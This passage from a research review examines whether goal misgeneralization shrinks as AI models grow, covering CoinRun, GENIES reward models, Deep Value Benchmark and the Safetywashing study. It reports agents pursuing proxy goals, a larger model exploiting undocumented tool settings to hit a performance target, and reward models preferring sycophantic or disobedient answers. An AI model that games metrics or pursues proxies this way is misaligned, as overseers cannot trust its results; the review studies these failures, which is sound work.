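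The researchers also tried training methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In the corner maze, with 1% distinguishing levels, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese, while drawing levels at random did not. The network design and the underlying mix of levels were the same, so the difference came from how levels were selected during training.

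These thresholds suggest when the capability argument might still work. If 10% of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that ignores the intended goal can score up to 10 points lower in training, so the training score carries some information about goals. If only 0.1% are distinguishing, the agent can lose at most 0.1 points, and the score carries almost no information about goals.

Relevant evidence in training does not always prevent goal misgeneralization, either. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. The agent sometimes earned rewards for apples but never for shields. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly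 like one trained on 200-step episodes.

### Equal scores, different goals

A simpler example from Shah and colleagues doesn't use a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by adding up the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, each multiplied by a weight. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. But both times she took a nonstop night flight over cheaper or daytime flights with a stop, so her dislike of stops alone explains both choices. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit her choices just as well, but an assistant with those weights gives higher scores to expensive flights and night flights, and in the test it books the worst flight on offer.

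Both sets of weights are right on all the training data, and the assistant always finds the flight that its weights favour. Getting better at searching flights would not help, but another example from Alice would help if she had to choose between two nonstop flights.

Sometimes experimenters have to stipulate which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials that left out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. With the same skill at mazes, the agent showed the intended behaviour 89% of the time if the designers wanted yellow things, but at most 11% of the time if they wanted lines.

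Equal training scores also cause a statistical problem. Tests for goal misgeneralization usually start with agents that do well in training, so agents of every size may score close to the maximum. Suppose their true success rates on ordinary levels all lie between 97% and 99%. A test on 1,000 levels measures a rate of 98% to within about 0.9 points, so measurement error would cover much of the spread. Fitting a baseline requires models whose scores on ordinary levels differ, and these agents' scores would differ too little to fit a reliable line.

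### Three outcomes instead of two

A classifier's answer is right or wrong. An agent on a distinguishing test can succeed, pursue the proxy, or do nothing coherent. Let c be the chance that the agent behaves competently under the shift, and g the chance that competent behaviour serves the intended goal. Then

success = c · g
proxy pursuit = c · (1 − g)
incompetence = 1 − c,

and the three add up to 1.

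The table uses invented numbers for a small and a large model. Only competence differs between them.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Competence under the shift, c | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Share of competent runs that serve the intended goal, g | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Success | 30% | 57% |
| Proxy pursuit | 20% | 38% |
| Incompetence | 50% | 5% |
| All failures | 70% | 43% |

Gains in capability can make the trend look better or worse, depending on which failures a researcher counts. Between these two models, the rate of all failures falls from 70% to 43%, while the rate of competent pursuit of the wrong goal rises from 20% to 38%. In both models, 40% of competent runs pursue the proxy goal.

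The total failure rate can fall even as the goals get worse. At c = 0.95, the large model would succeed more often than the small one as long as its g stayed above about 0.32. But its g would have to rise from 0.60 to about 0.79 to keep proxy pursuit at 20%. Goal misgeneralization, as researchers define it, becomes rarer only if the share of competent runs that pursue the proxy shrinks faster than competence grows.

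Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization depends on capability. If the training levels are too uniform to teach robust skills, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions, which then fail under distribution shift. A weak agent may show little goal misgeneralization only because it can't pursue any goal in a new situation.

We can't get c and g from the published CoinRun results, because c is competence under the shift and Langosco and colleagues measured failures of competence only on training levels.

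### When more skill does more harm

Shah and colleagues observed that rising competence did damage within a single training run. Their agent moved around a small grid world and earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more trees were standing. The best strategy was to chop sustainably. At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped, so there were usually ten trees. While it was this unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" required the same behaviour.

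Once the agent became skilled, the two goals required different behavior. It cleared all the trees in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover. The agent's own competence caused this distribution shift, which the experimenters had not designed, so this is another way a shift can depend on the model.

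*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates the general problem using the example of a planning agent. The agent has a learned transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a learned reward model, which estimates how good a state is. It uses the transition model to predict where many possible sequences of actions would lead, adds up the estimated rewards for each, and follows the sequence with the highest total.

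Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, because the agent's plans would work more often in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

Suppose the reward model favours the corner of a maze instead of the cheese, the corner is ten steps away, and one wrong prediction makes the plan fail. A transition model that is right 90% of the time at each step gets the agent to the corner on about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). One that is right 99% of the time succeeds on about 90%. Better prediction raises c from 0.35 to 0.90 but leaves g at zero.

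The argument assumes that the reward model stays the same while the transition model improves. A larger network might improve both, since Koch and colleagues suggested that more capacity could help an agent model the true reward. Ngo and colleagues doubt that this happens automatically. A highly capable model might understand which goal its developers wanted, but the training algorithm determines the model's goals. It favours low training loss and other properties such as simplicity, and a simple goal can be undesirable. They also cite studies in which smaller language models commonly ignored false labels in a prompt, while larger ones detected the consistent error and produced more falsehoods.

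In recent tests of AI agents, larger models were safer than smaller ones in some cases and less safe in others. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents under pressure to meet a performance target. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, 12.5% of the cases were regressions, where the model with 20 billion parameters behaved safely and the one with 120 billion did not. The larger model read the source code of its tools and exploited settings or undocumented branches it found there, while the smaller one ran the tools with default settings and accepted the result. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and regressed in only 1.2%.

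The gpt-oss result loosely fits the planner argument. The larger model was better at finding ways to do the wrong thing, but these agents had an explicit target to meet, so their failures were closer to gaming a metric than to learning a proxy from ambiguous training. The Qwen result suggests that greater capability can also help a model recognise and respect a constraint.

### Collecting the coin by accident

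The split into c and g counts every success as pursuit of the intended goal, even when a CoinRun agent hits the coin by chance.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%.

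The trained agent's advantage is only 3.63 points, and Armstrong and colleagues think avoiding monsters, avoiding lava and not getting stuck could plausibly explain all of it. They also saw the agent move right past coins and, in one level, keep jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Let a be the chance that a competent run towards the proxy collects the coin anyway. Then

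success = c · [g + (1 − g) · a].

If g is zero and a is 0.6, success rises from 30% to 57% as c rises from 0.50 to 0.95. These success rates match the table, but here the agent never pursues the coin. You can't tell from success rates alone whether an agent pursues the coin in 60% of competent runs or ignores it and reaches it by accident equally often. A more skilled agent also survives longer and passes more coins, so accidental success increases with capability.

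The CoinRun figures show how much luck can inflate a score. The random policy missed 44.5% of the coins, and the trained agent collected 3.63 percentage points more than it did. Even if all of that gain came from pursuing the coin and none from skill, the agent was going for the coin on only about 8% (3.63/44.5) of the levels where luck would have failed, far below its 59% score.

The invisible coin that Langosco and colleagues used is a better control for luck than a random policy, which differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in its tendency to seek coins. Even when the coin was always at the end of the level in training, their agents missed it less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicted, which suggests a weak tendency to seek it. Shah and colleagues found almost no such tendency, as their agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. The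 groups used different training algorithms and networks, which may account for the difference.

Armstrong and colleagues note that their 59.13% is quite different from the results of Langosco and colleagues. A researcher from the earlier study confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines and agreed that the new scoring method was reasonable.

The choice of baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. Armstrong and colleagues presented a proprietary method called ACE, which forms two hypotheses about the true reward and uses one bit of human feedback to choose between them. The ACE agent collected the coin in 71.70% of the levels, about a fifth more often than the standard agent. But it beat the random policy by 16.20 points, more than four times the standard agent's margin of 3.63. Subtracting chance is the right way to compare the two agents, although the ACE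 agent also had some extra training on the test levels and may have gained skill there.

### Can we separate competence from goals?

The accounting still works even if c and g are not really separate and it makes no sense to hold one fixed while the other improves, because we can still sort runs into successes, proxy pursuit and incoherent failures. But it would then be a problem to interpret g as the goal that the model learned.

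Langosco and colleagues defend the distinction for reinforcement learning, where capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding what it rewards. They concede that the two are hard to separate in supervised learning. Shah and colleagues, for instance, discuss a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. We can describe it as pursuing the goal of detecting snow or as never having learned to recognize a wolf.

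The distinction is not always clear in reinforcement learning either. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and its estimate peaked just before the end wall. The permeable-wall test showed that the actor had learned to run right. Because the two parts learned different proxies, it is unclear which one represents the agent's goal.

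An agent can also look incompetent because of its goal. In one level described by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent stayed stuck on the left, away from some monsters. The ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ends the level, so the monsters no longer mattered. The standard agent's run would be scored as a failure of competence, although with a different goal the monsters would not have been an obstacle.

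Competence can also differ between goals. For example, suppose the two invented agents from the start, which collected 20 and 40 coins on 100 levels, each also ran to the right-hand end without the coin on 45 levels. Then g is 20/65, or 0.31, for the small agent and 40/85, or 0.47, for the large one.

Here g rose by half, although the larger agent was no more inclined to choose the coin. The gain came from a skill that only the intended goal requires. This is why the ability clause in Shah and colleagues' definition matters. A comparison of goals should use only levels where the agent could have achieved either one.

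A single change can reduce both capability and goal misgeneralization. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that plan by proposing targets and judging whether they can reach them. Correcting false beliefs about which targets are reachable reduces capability misgeneralization, because judging a target requires an agent to know what it can do. It also reduces goal misgeneralization, because the agent is less likely to favour problematic targets. The paper treats the distinction between the two as a sensible abstraction for describing behaviour, but its method was not designed around that distinction.

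Scale may also change what a model learns from the same data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned language models of different sizes to reason, using the same training data and procedure for each. More capable models tended to learn reasoning patterns that carried over to other tasks, while less capable ones tended to imitate surface features of the examples, such as their length. If something similar happens with goals, a larger model could learn the intended goal where a smaller one learns a proxy, and g would rise with size. However, the experiments measured reasoning, and examples of good reasoning contain more than surface features for a capable model to learn. CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end contain nothing that favours the coin over the wall as the goal.

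Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose a way to measure a similar split. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that is the same on every attempt, as we would expect from a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes between attempts, and error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error. Measuring it helps with an ambiguity in g, since a value of 0.6 could come from an agent that always pursues the coin on the same 60% of levels or from one whose goal changes between attempts at the same level.

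However, bias can come from missing knowledge rather than a wrong goal, because a model that lacks a fact may give the same wrong answer every time. The split between bias and variance also depends partly on ability. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability p on each attempt. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore p. If the model improves from 20% to 60% on this question, its errors become more incoherent, regardless of any change in its goals.

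Hägele and colleagues found no single effect of scale. In the Qwen3 family of language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. They then trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. The group takes this to suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

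This is the opposite of the capability hypothesis, since scale improved the objective more than the execution. But every training example came from an algorithm with the same objective, so the networks had no proxy to learn. Hägele and colleagues expect a model's average deviation from its training objective to approach zero as capability increases, which would leave badly specified objectives as the main source of consistent error. That is reasonable where training determines what the model should do, but in a distinguishing test, an agent that matches its training objective perfectly on every level it has seen can still run past the coin.

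## What has been found when misgeneralization is compared across model sizes?

Few researchers have compared models of several sizes on tests that separate an intended goal from a proxy goal. The most detailed comparison, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), uses language models that are small by today's standards. It studies reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Developers use reward models in place of human judges when they train an assistant. If a reward model has learned to prefer something that only looks like following instructions, the assistant can learn the same preference.

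The group made reward models from Meta's LLaMA language models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and from an open reproduction of LLaMA with 3 billion. They replaced each model's last layer with one that gives a response a single score, and the response with the higher score is taken as the better one. They fine-tuned each model on pairs of responses from one dataset, the source, and tested it on pairs from another, the target. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The study covers 69 combinations of source and target.

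### Extreme shifts and probing shifts

In an "extreme" shift, the target data differ greatly from the source data but were not chosen to expose a particular mistake. Examples are moving from cooking questions to maths, from easy problems to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The models did well on many of these shifts. For example, after tuning on Python programming, LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

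A "probing" shift distinguishes following instructions from a specific behavior that resembles it. In one, the better response is the shorter one in every source pair and the longer one in the target pairs. Another offers the responder $100 to disobey, for example by writing in capitals when the instruction forbids them. Others test whether the model prefers flattery, typical human reasoning errors, or a correct answer when the instruction asks for a wrong one. These are distinguishing tests, although the model only chooses between two texts and does not act in an environment.

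LLaMA-30B often failed the probing tests. After tuning on a general mix of instructions and exam questions, it preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Clymer and colleagues conclude that it had learned other features that correlate with good answers in the source data.

### Three accuracies and two ratios

A reward model may fail on Spanish instructions because it learned the wrong thing in tuning, or because it barely knows Spanish. To tell these apart, the group measured three accuracies on each target dataset:

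- S is the accuracy of the model tuned on the source data.
- T, the target-tuned capability, is the accuracy the model reaches after tuning on up to 650 examples from the target dataset itself, using the best of seven tuning methods.
- Z is the accuracy of the untuned model, which picks whichever response it finds less surprising as a piece of text. The technical term is lower perplexity.

T resembles the quick-tuning test of capability that Shah and colleagues proposed. For some targets, the group computed T on a cleaned copy of the data. In the flattery tests, for instance, certain prompts always appear with the correct answer, so a model tuned on the original data could score well just by recognizing those prompts.

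The two measures are then

Elicitation = S / T and Differential Elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

Elicitation controls for ability by counting only the examples a model is capable of getting right and measuring the share it does get right. Differential Elicitation also controls for the model's performance before tuning, so it measures how much the tuning added.

The table shows LLaMA-30B on five probing targets. The accuracies come from the study, and the last two columns follow from the formulas.

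| Tuned on | Tested on | S | Z | T | S/T | (S − Z)/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 0.63 | +0.19 |
| Python programming | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| Maths | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Pattern puzzles | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.13 | −0.24 |
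| Pattern puzzles | Echoing a user's mistake | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 0.98 | +0.44 |

The fourth row shows the clearest failure. The model can solve these puzzles, since it gets every one right after a little tuning on the right data. But after tuning on pattern puzzles, it chose the tempting wrong answer 87% of the time, far above the 50% expected by chance.

Elicitation is a better measure than Differential Elicitation for comparing model sizes. Larger models may have better defaults from pretraining, and subtracting Z removes that part of the effect of scale. Differential Elicitation can also hide a complete failure. On the shift from short to long responses, LLaMA-30B's Differential Elicitation was 0.00 after standard tuning, while random guessing scored +0.52. The tuned model must therefore have chosen the wrong response almost every time, just as the untuned model did.

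Elicitation also has a weakness, because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose a small model has an S of 55% and a T of 60%, and a large one has an S of 80% and a T of 95%. Elicitation is 0.92 for the small model and 0.84 for the large one, so the small model looks better. But guessing alone would score 50%. Measured from chance, the small model used half of its ability (5 of 10 points) and the large one used two thirds (30 of 45).

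Elicitation compares a model with its own best result on the same test. Unlike effective robustness, it needs no trend line, so it also works on shifts where no such line exists.

### What improved with size

On extreme shifts, S, T and Z all rose with model size, and S rose faster than Z. On probing shifts, S did not improve on average. Larger reward models judged unfamiliar material better, but they were no better at distinguishing instruction-following from behavior that resembles it.

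The group suspected that S pulled ahead of Z because larger models rely less on how expected a response sounds. If so, the mistakes of a tuned model should look less and less like those of the same model before tuning. They measured this with

overlap = (examples both got wrong) / (examples at least one got wrong).

The overlap between the tuned and untuned models' mistakes grew with model size. Overlap here means shared mistakes as a proportion of all the mistakes made by either model. If a tuned model makes 30 mistakes, the untuned one makes 50, and they share 25, the overlap is 25/55, or 45%. Chance can't explain the rise, since two models that make fewer mistakes should share a smaller proportion of them by accident. One possible reason is that a stronger model's remaining mistakes are concentrated on very hard or mislabelled examples, which both versions miss. A more worrying one is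 that preferences from pretraining are harder to change in larger models.

LLaMA-30B's results are consistent with the second reason. Across the 69 shifts, its accuracy correlated strongly with the untuned model's accuracy (r = 0.7). It agreed with the untuned model on 70% of the target examples and with the correct answers on 66%. Clymer and colleagues tested whether the model had simply learned to prefer expected-sounding text and found little support for this. They lean towards the broader explanation that features common in pretraining data are more salient to the model, but call their evidence weak.

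### Does this support the capability explanation?

The flat result on probing shifts is evidence against the expectation that performance on goal tests improves with general skill, as accuracy does on ordinary shifts. It fits the capability hypothesis well, which predicts gains on tests that need only competence and none on tests where competence is already sufficient. LLaMA-30B's T was close to 1 on most shifts, so it had little to gain from more ability. If the smaller models had a lower T on the probing tests, their equal S would mean that Elicitation fell with size.

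These results fit the goal hypothesis less well, since larger models did not pick up the intended criterion more often on average. The faster rise of S on extreme shifts could slightly support the hypothesis, but Clymer and colleagues compared that rise with Z, not T, so ability may account for all of it.

Across shifts, LLaMA-30B's S hardly correlated with its T (r < 0.07), so the model did not fail mainly on the tests that were too hard for it. Ability may still matter when a weak model is compared with a strong one, because this correlation comes from a single model whose T varied too little to reveal much of a relationship.

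The group also checked whether small models predict large ones by correlating each model's accuracy on the 69 shifts with LLaMA-30B's. The correlation was 0.74 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.90 for the 7-billion one and 0.95 for the 13-billion one. The same shifts were therefore hard at every size, which suggests that the source data and the pretraining matter more than size does. The result also helps anyone who wants to test a remedy on a small model, with less compute. But a correlation ignores any gain that all the shifts share, so it would have been perfect even if the large model had scored ten points higher on every test. The smallest model was also the weakest predictor, although it came from a different developer.

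Changing the training data could matter much more than changing the model's size. Adding 6 target examples to a training set of 650 greatly improved accuracy on some shifts, including the test for echoing a user's mistakes. The preference for short responses was harder to remove and remained even when 10% of the training examples contradicted it. Langosco and colleagues found the same contrast between their coin and cheese games.

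The tuning method also affected generalization at the same model size. One method finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones, and judges new responses by it. On the 15 hardest shifts, it reached an average Differential Elicitation of 12% out of a possible 48% or so, against 4% for standard fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning generalized worse even though it was more accurate when trained and tested on the same target data (94% against 86%).

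Clymer and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested only reward models, and models that write their own responses may behave differently. The models were all within about a factor of ten in size, so the trends may not extend to much larger ones. A model can also do well on their tasks by imitating human judgement, so the tasks don't cover the superhuman systems they are ultimately concerned about.

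They are most critical of T. Tuning on target data is supposed to bring out an ability the model already has, but it may teach a new one. LLaMA-7B reached 99% on difficult ordering puzzles after a short tuning run. The group found this suspicious because such puzzles are simple enough for a network to learn a special-purpose procedure. If it did, T would be too high and Elicitation too low. Even an accurate T wouldn't show that the model has a general concept of following instructions.

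### Language models in 2025 and 2026

A search of arXiv, mainly for work from 2025 and 2026, found only a few studies that compare reliance on a proxy at three or more model sizes. The search covered goal misgeneralization and reliance on shortcuts by model size, and larger networks in reinforcement learning. It did not cover reward hacking by model size or work published only on websites and forums, so there may be more such studies.

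The closest match is *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Post-training turns a raw language model into an assistant, using many datasets that each teach one kind of behaviour. Those datasets also contain accidental patterns. In the data for Tülu 3, an open assistant model, about 250 examples show the model rejecting a false claim about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. These examples were meant to teach it to correct false premises, but it also learned to deny true ones asked in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples or adding examples with true claims reduced the problem.

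The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3 share the same supervised fine-tuning data, which makes them a cleaner comparison across sizes than most. Murray and colleagues tested three accidental patterns: shorter answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, code without an introduction after the phrase "Write a Python function", and a particular solution format when a maths question came with a character's backstory. For each, they inserted the trigger into ordinary prompts and measured how much the behaviour changed. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them, and there was no obvious trend with size.

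Comparing each model with itself on unaltered prompts controls for its default behaviour, much as subtracting Z does, but not for capability. A model with poor Malay might write short answers in Malay regardless of what it learned from the data, which would make the smallest model seem to follow the pattern more than it does.

Murray and colleagues also report an error that plainly isn't caused by a lack of ability. Asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers ran an automated search for prompts that provoke such errors, and 52% of the final prompts for Haiku made it wrongly contradict the user, compared with 39% for Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Opus 4.5. This looks like improvement with scale, since Haiku is the bottom of the range and Opus the top, but Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes. For unnecessary code, the figures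 were 28%, 15% and 32%, which show no such trend.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model infers what a person cares about or copies a surface habit. For example, a patient might always choose doctors who explain treatments carefully, all of whom happen to be family doctors. A good assistant would recommend another careful explainer, whatever the specialty. In the benchmark, the model reads 5, 20 or 40 of a user's choices in which a value, such as avoiding harm, always appears with a surface feature, such as formal language. It then predicts the user's choice when one option has the value and the other has the surface feature. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

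Nine models scored 0.30 on average, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because every example supports both readings equally. The three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.35 (nano), 0.23 (mini) and 0.24 (full). Llama 3 scored 0.37 with 8 billion parameters and 0.24 with 70 billion, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.40 and the smaller Flash-Lite scored 0.34. The smaller model scored higher in three of the five pairwise comparisons within a model family.

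Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't help, and the numbers support that. They don't show that larger models have worse preferences, because nothing in the comparison controls for capability by size. Suppose a model notices some pattern in the user's choices with probability c and otherwise guesses. Let g be the share of the noticed patterns that are the value. Then

score = c · g + (1 − c) · 0.5.

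With g fixed at 0.2, a model with c = 0.4 scores 0.38 and one with c = 0.9 scores 0.23. The values of g and c are invented, but the resulting scores are close to those of the two Llama models. A larger model could therefore score lower just because it guesses less, even if g stays the same.

When the researchers told the models which value a user held, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time (pooled across models), so they can recognise a value in a description. Inferring it from a series of choices seems to be harder for them. Telling the models to go by underlying values and not surface preferences raised the average score only to 0.33. Following the surface feature may not be a mistake here, since the user's past choices fit it perfectly, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable.

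One result clearly points to larger models being worse, but on a related problem called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow flawed data makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared 12 models and found that larger ones were more susceptible. Model size correlated with the effect at r = 0.67 after fine-tuning on code and r = 0.90 after fine-tuning on medical data. The effect appeared consistently in models above 200 billion parameters but not in those below 70 billion.

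These correlations are with parameter count alone. A larger model may start with a higher alignment score, which leaves more room for the score to drop, or it may learn more from the same fine-tuning data. The setting also differs from goal misgeneralization because the fine-tuning data themselves are bad.

Comparing models of the same size makes it easier to control for capability. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. Before the final stages of training, one version read 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another read as many about AI systems that behave badly, and the third read neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning and scored about equally on science questions and programming problems, so general ability can't explain differences in their behaviour. The versions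 differed in the expected order on questions close to the documents, but their average alignment scores on realistic agent tasks were not significantly different. An earlier study by Tice and colleagues, which proposed the method but did not test it on frontier models, found larger gaps on the same questions. Results from small models may therefore not carry over to large ones, although the training pipelines differed in more than size.

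### Reinforcement learning

The search found no study that measures goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents at three or more network sizes. *STEVE-1* gives a single example that compares amounts of data. The rest of the recent work varies other things, such as the training method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

The largest recent experiment varies the order of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. For each agent, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. The agents had stable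 preferences, although their training had never required them to choose between objects.

Agents mostly followed shape more than colour, but their preferences also depended on their training history. They still favoured features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked those features. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Swapping the order of the two training stages could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing.

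Differences in training order complicate any comparison of model sizes. Developers train current language models in several stages and often change those stages from one generation to the next. Two models of different sizes could therefore pursue different goals because they learned things in a different order, even if both had seen the same data by the end.

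## Do safety scores improve only because models become more capable?

Few studies compare models of different sizes on tests that separate an intended goal from a proxy, so people who want to know whether larger models are safer usually look at safety benchmarks, which test properties such as honesty, fairness and resistance to misuse. New models often score higher on these than their predecessors. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) investigates how closely such scores follow general ability. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

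### One number for capability

The group collected the scores of 26 chat models, which are tuned to hold conversations and follow instructions, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, from school-level maths to medical questions. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more.

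They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights form a list called PC₁, and

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This single number explained 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not had this tuning, it explained 78.3%. Llama 3 scored 4.58 with 70 billion parameters and 1.10 with 8 billion, while a Qwen model with half a billion scored −7.56. The score measures general ability, whereas GENIES measured each model's ability on the goal test itself.

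For each safety benchmark, the group reversed the scale where necessary so that higher meant safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the benchmark and the capability score. This correlation compares only how the two measures rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

As an example of a high correlation, Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. The group treats correlations below 40% as low.

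| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a language model acting as judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
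| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get around its safety training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make a weapon | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are common tests of alignment, but they reward answers that people like, and people like competent answers. Their scores had correlations of 79.8% and 61.5% with training compute, almost the same as with capability, so a developer could raise either score just by training a bigger model.

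The weapons result is largely expected, because a model that knows more in general also knows more about dangerous subjects. The sycophancy result is less obvious. Tuning models to please users is probably not the main cause, because the correlation was almost as negative in base models (−65.6%).

Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. This distinction resembles the one between competence and goals in an agent's success rate. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on it without measurement, because plausible arguments about which benchmarks track capability were often wrong.

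Tests of calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, show how capability can get into a safety score. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement.

The refinement term is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an answer given with a certain confidence is right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.24 for the first (lower is better).

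Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. Ren and colleagues recommend building the control for capability into the benchmark, as the second measure does, because they doubt that researchers will keep applying a separate correction. Early work on corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

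### A rank correlation and a residual

Ren and colleagues summarize a benchmark by its correlation with capability across all models, while effective robustness measures each model's distance from a baseline. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, score 50, 55, 60, 71 and 68 on a safety test, and a baseline fitted to ordinary models predicts 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The Spearman correlation is 90%, which suggests that the test mostly tracks capability. But the fourth model scores 6 points above its prediction and the fifth 2 points below, so the fourth may have had some training that helped.

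The rank correlation is simpler to calculate because it needs no fitted line or stretched axes, but it ignores how much a score changes. A test on which the strongest model beats the weakest by half a point can have the same 100% correlation as one where the gap is 50 points. Ren and colleagues use the word "slope" for this difference, though not very clearly. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that summarizes the paper, nostalgebraist wrote that the paper's methods section never mentions the term.

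Safety scores would also correlate highly with capability if scale improved the goals that models learn. Fitting a baseline to ordinary models of every size doesn't rule this out, because the baseline would already include any improvement in goals that usually comes with size. Developers who spend more on compute may also spend more on safety training, which could produce the same correlation. High correlations are therefore a good reason to distrust a rising safety score, but they don't show that the models' goals stayed the same.

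### Does a correlated property still matter?

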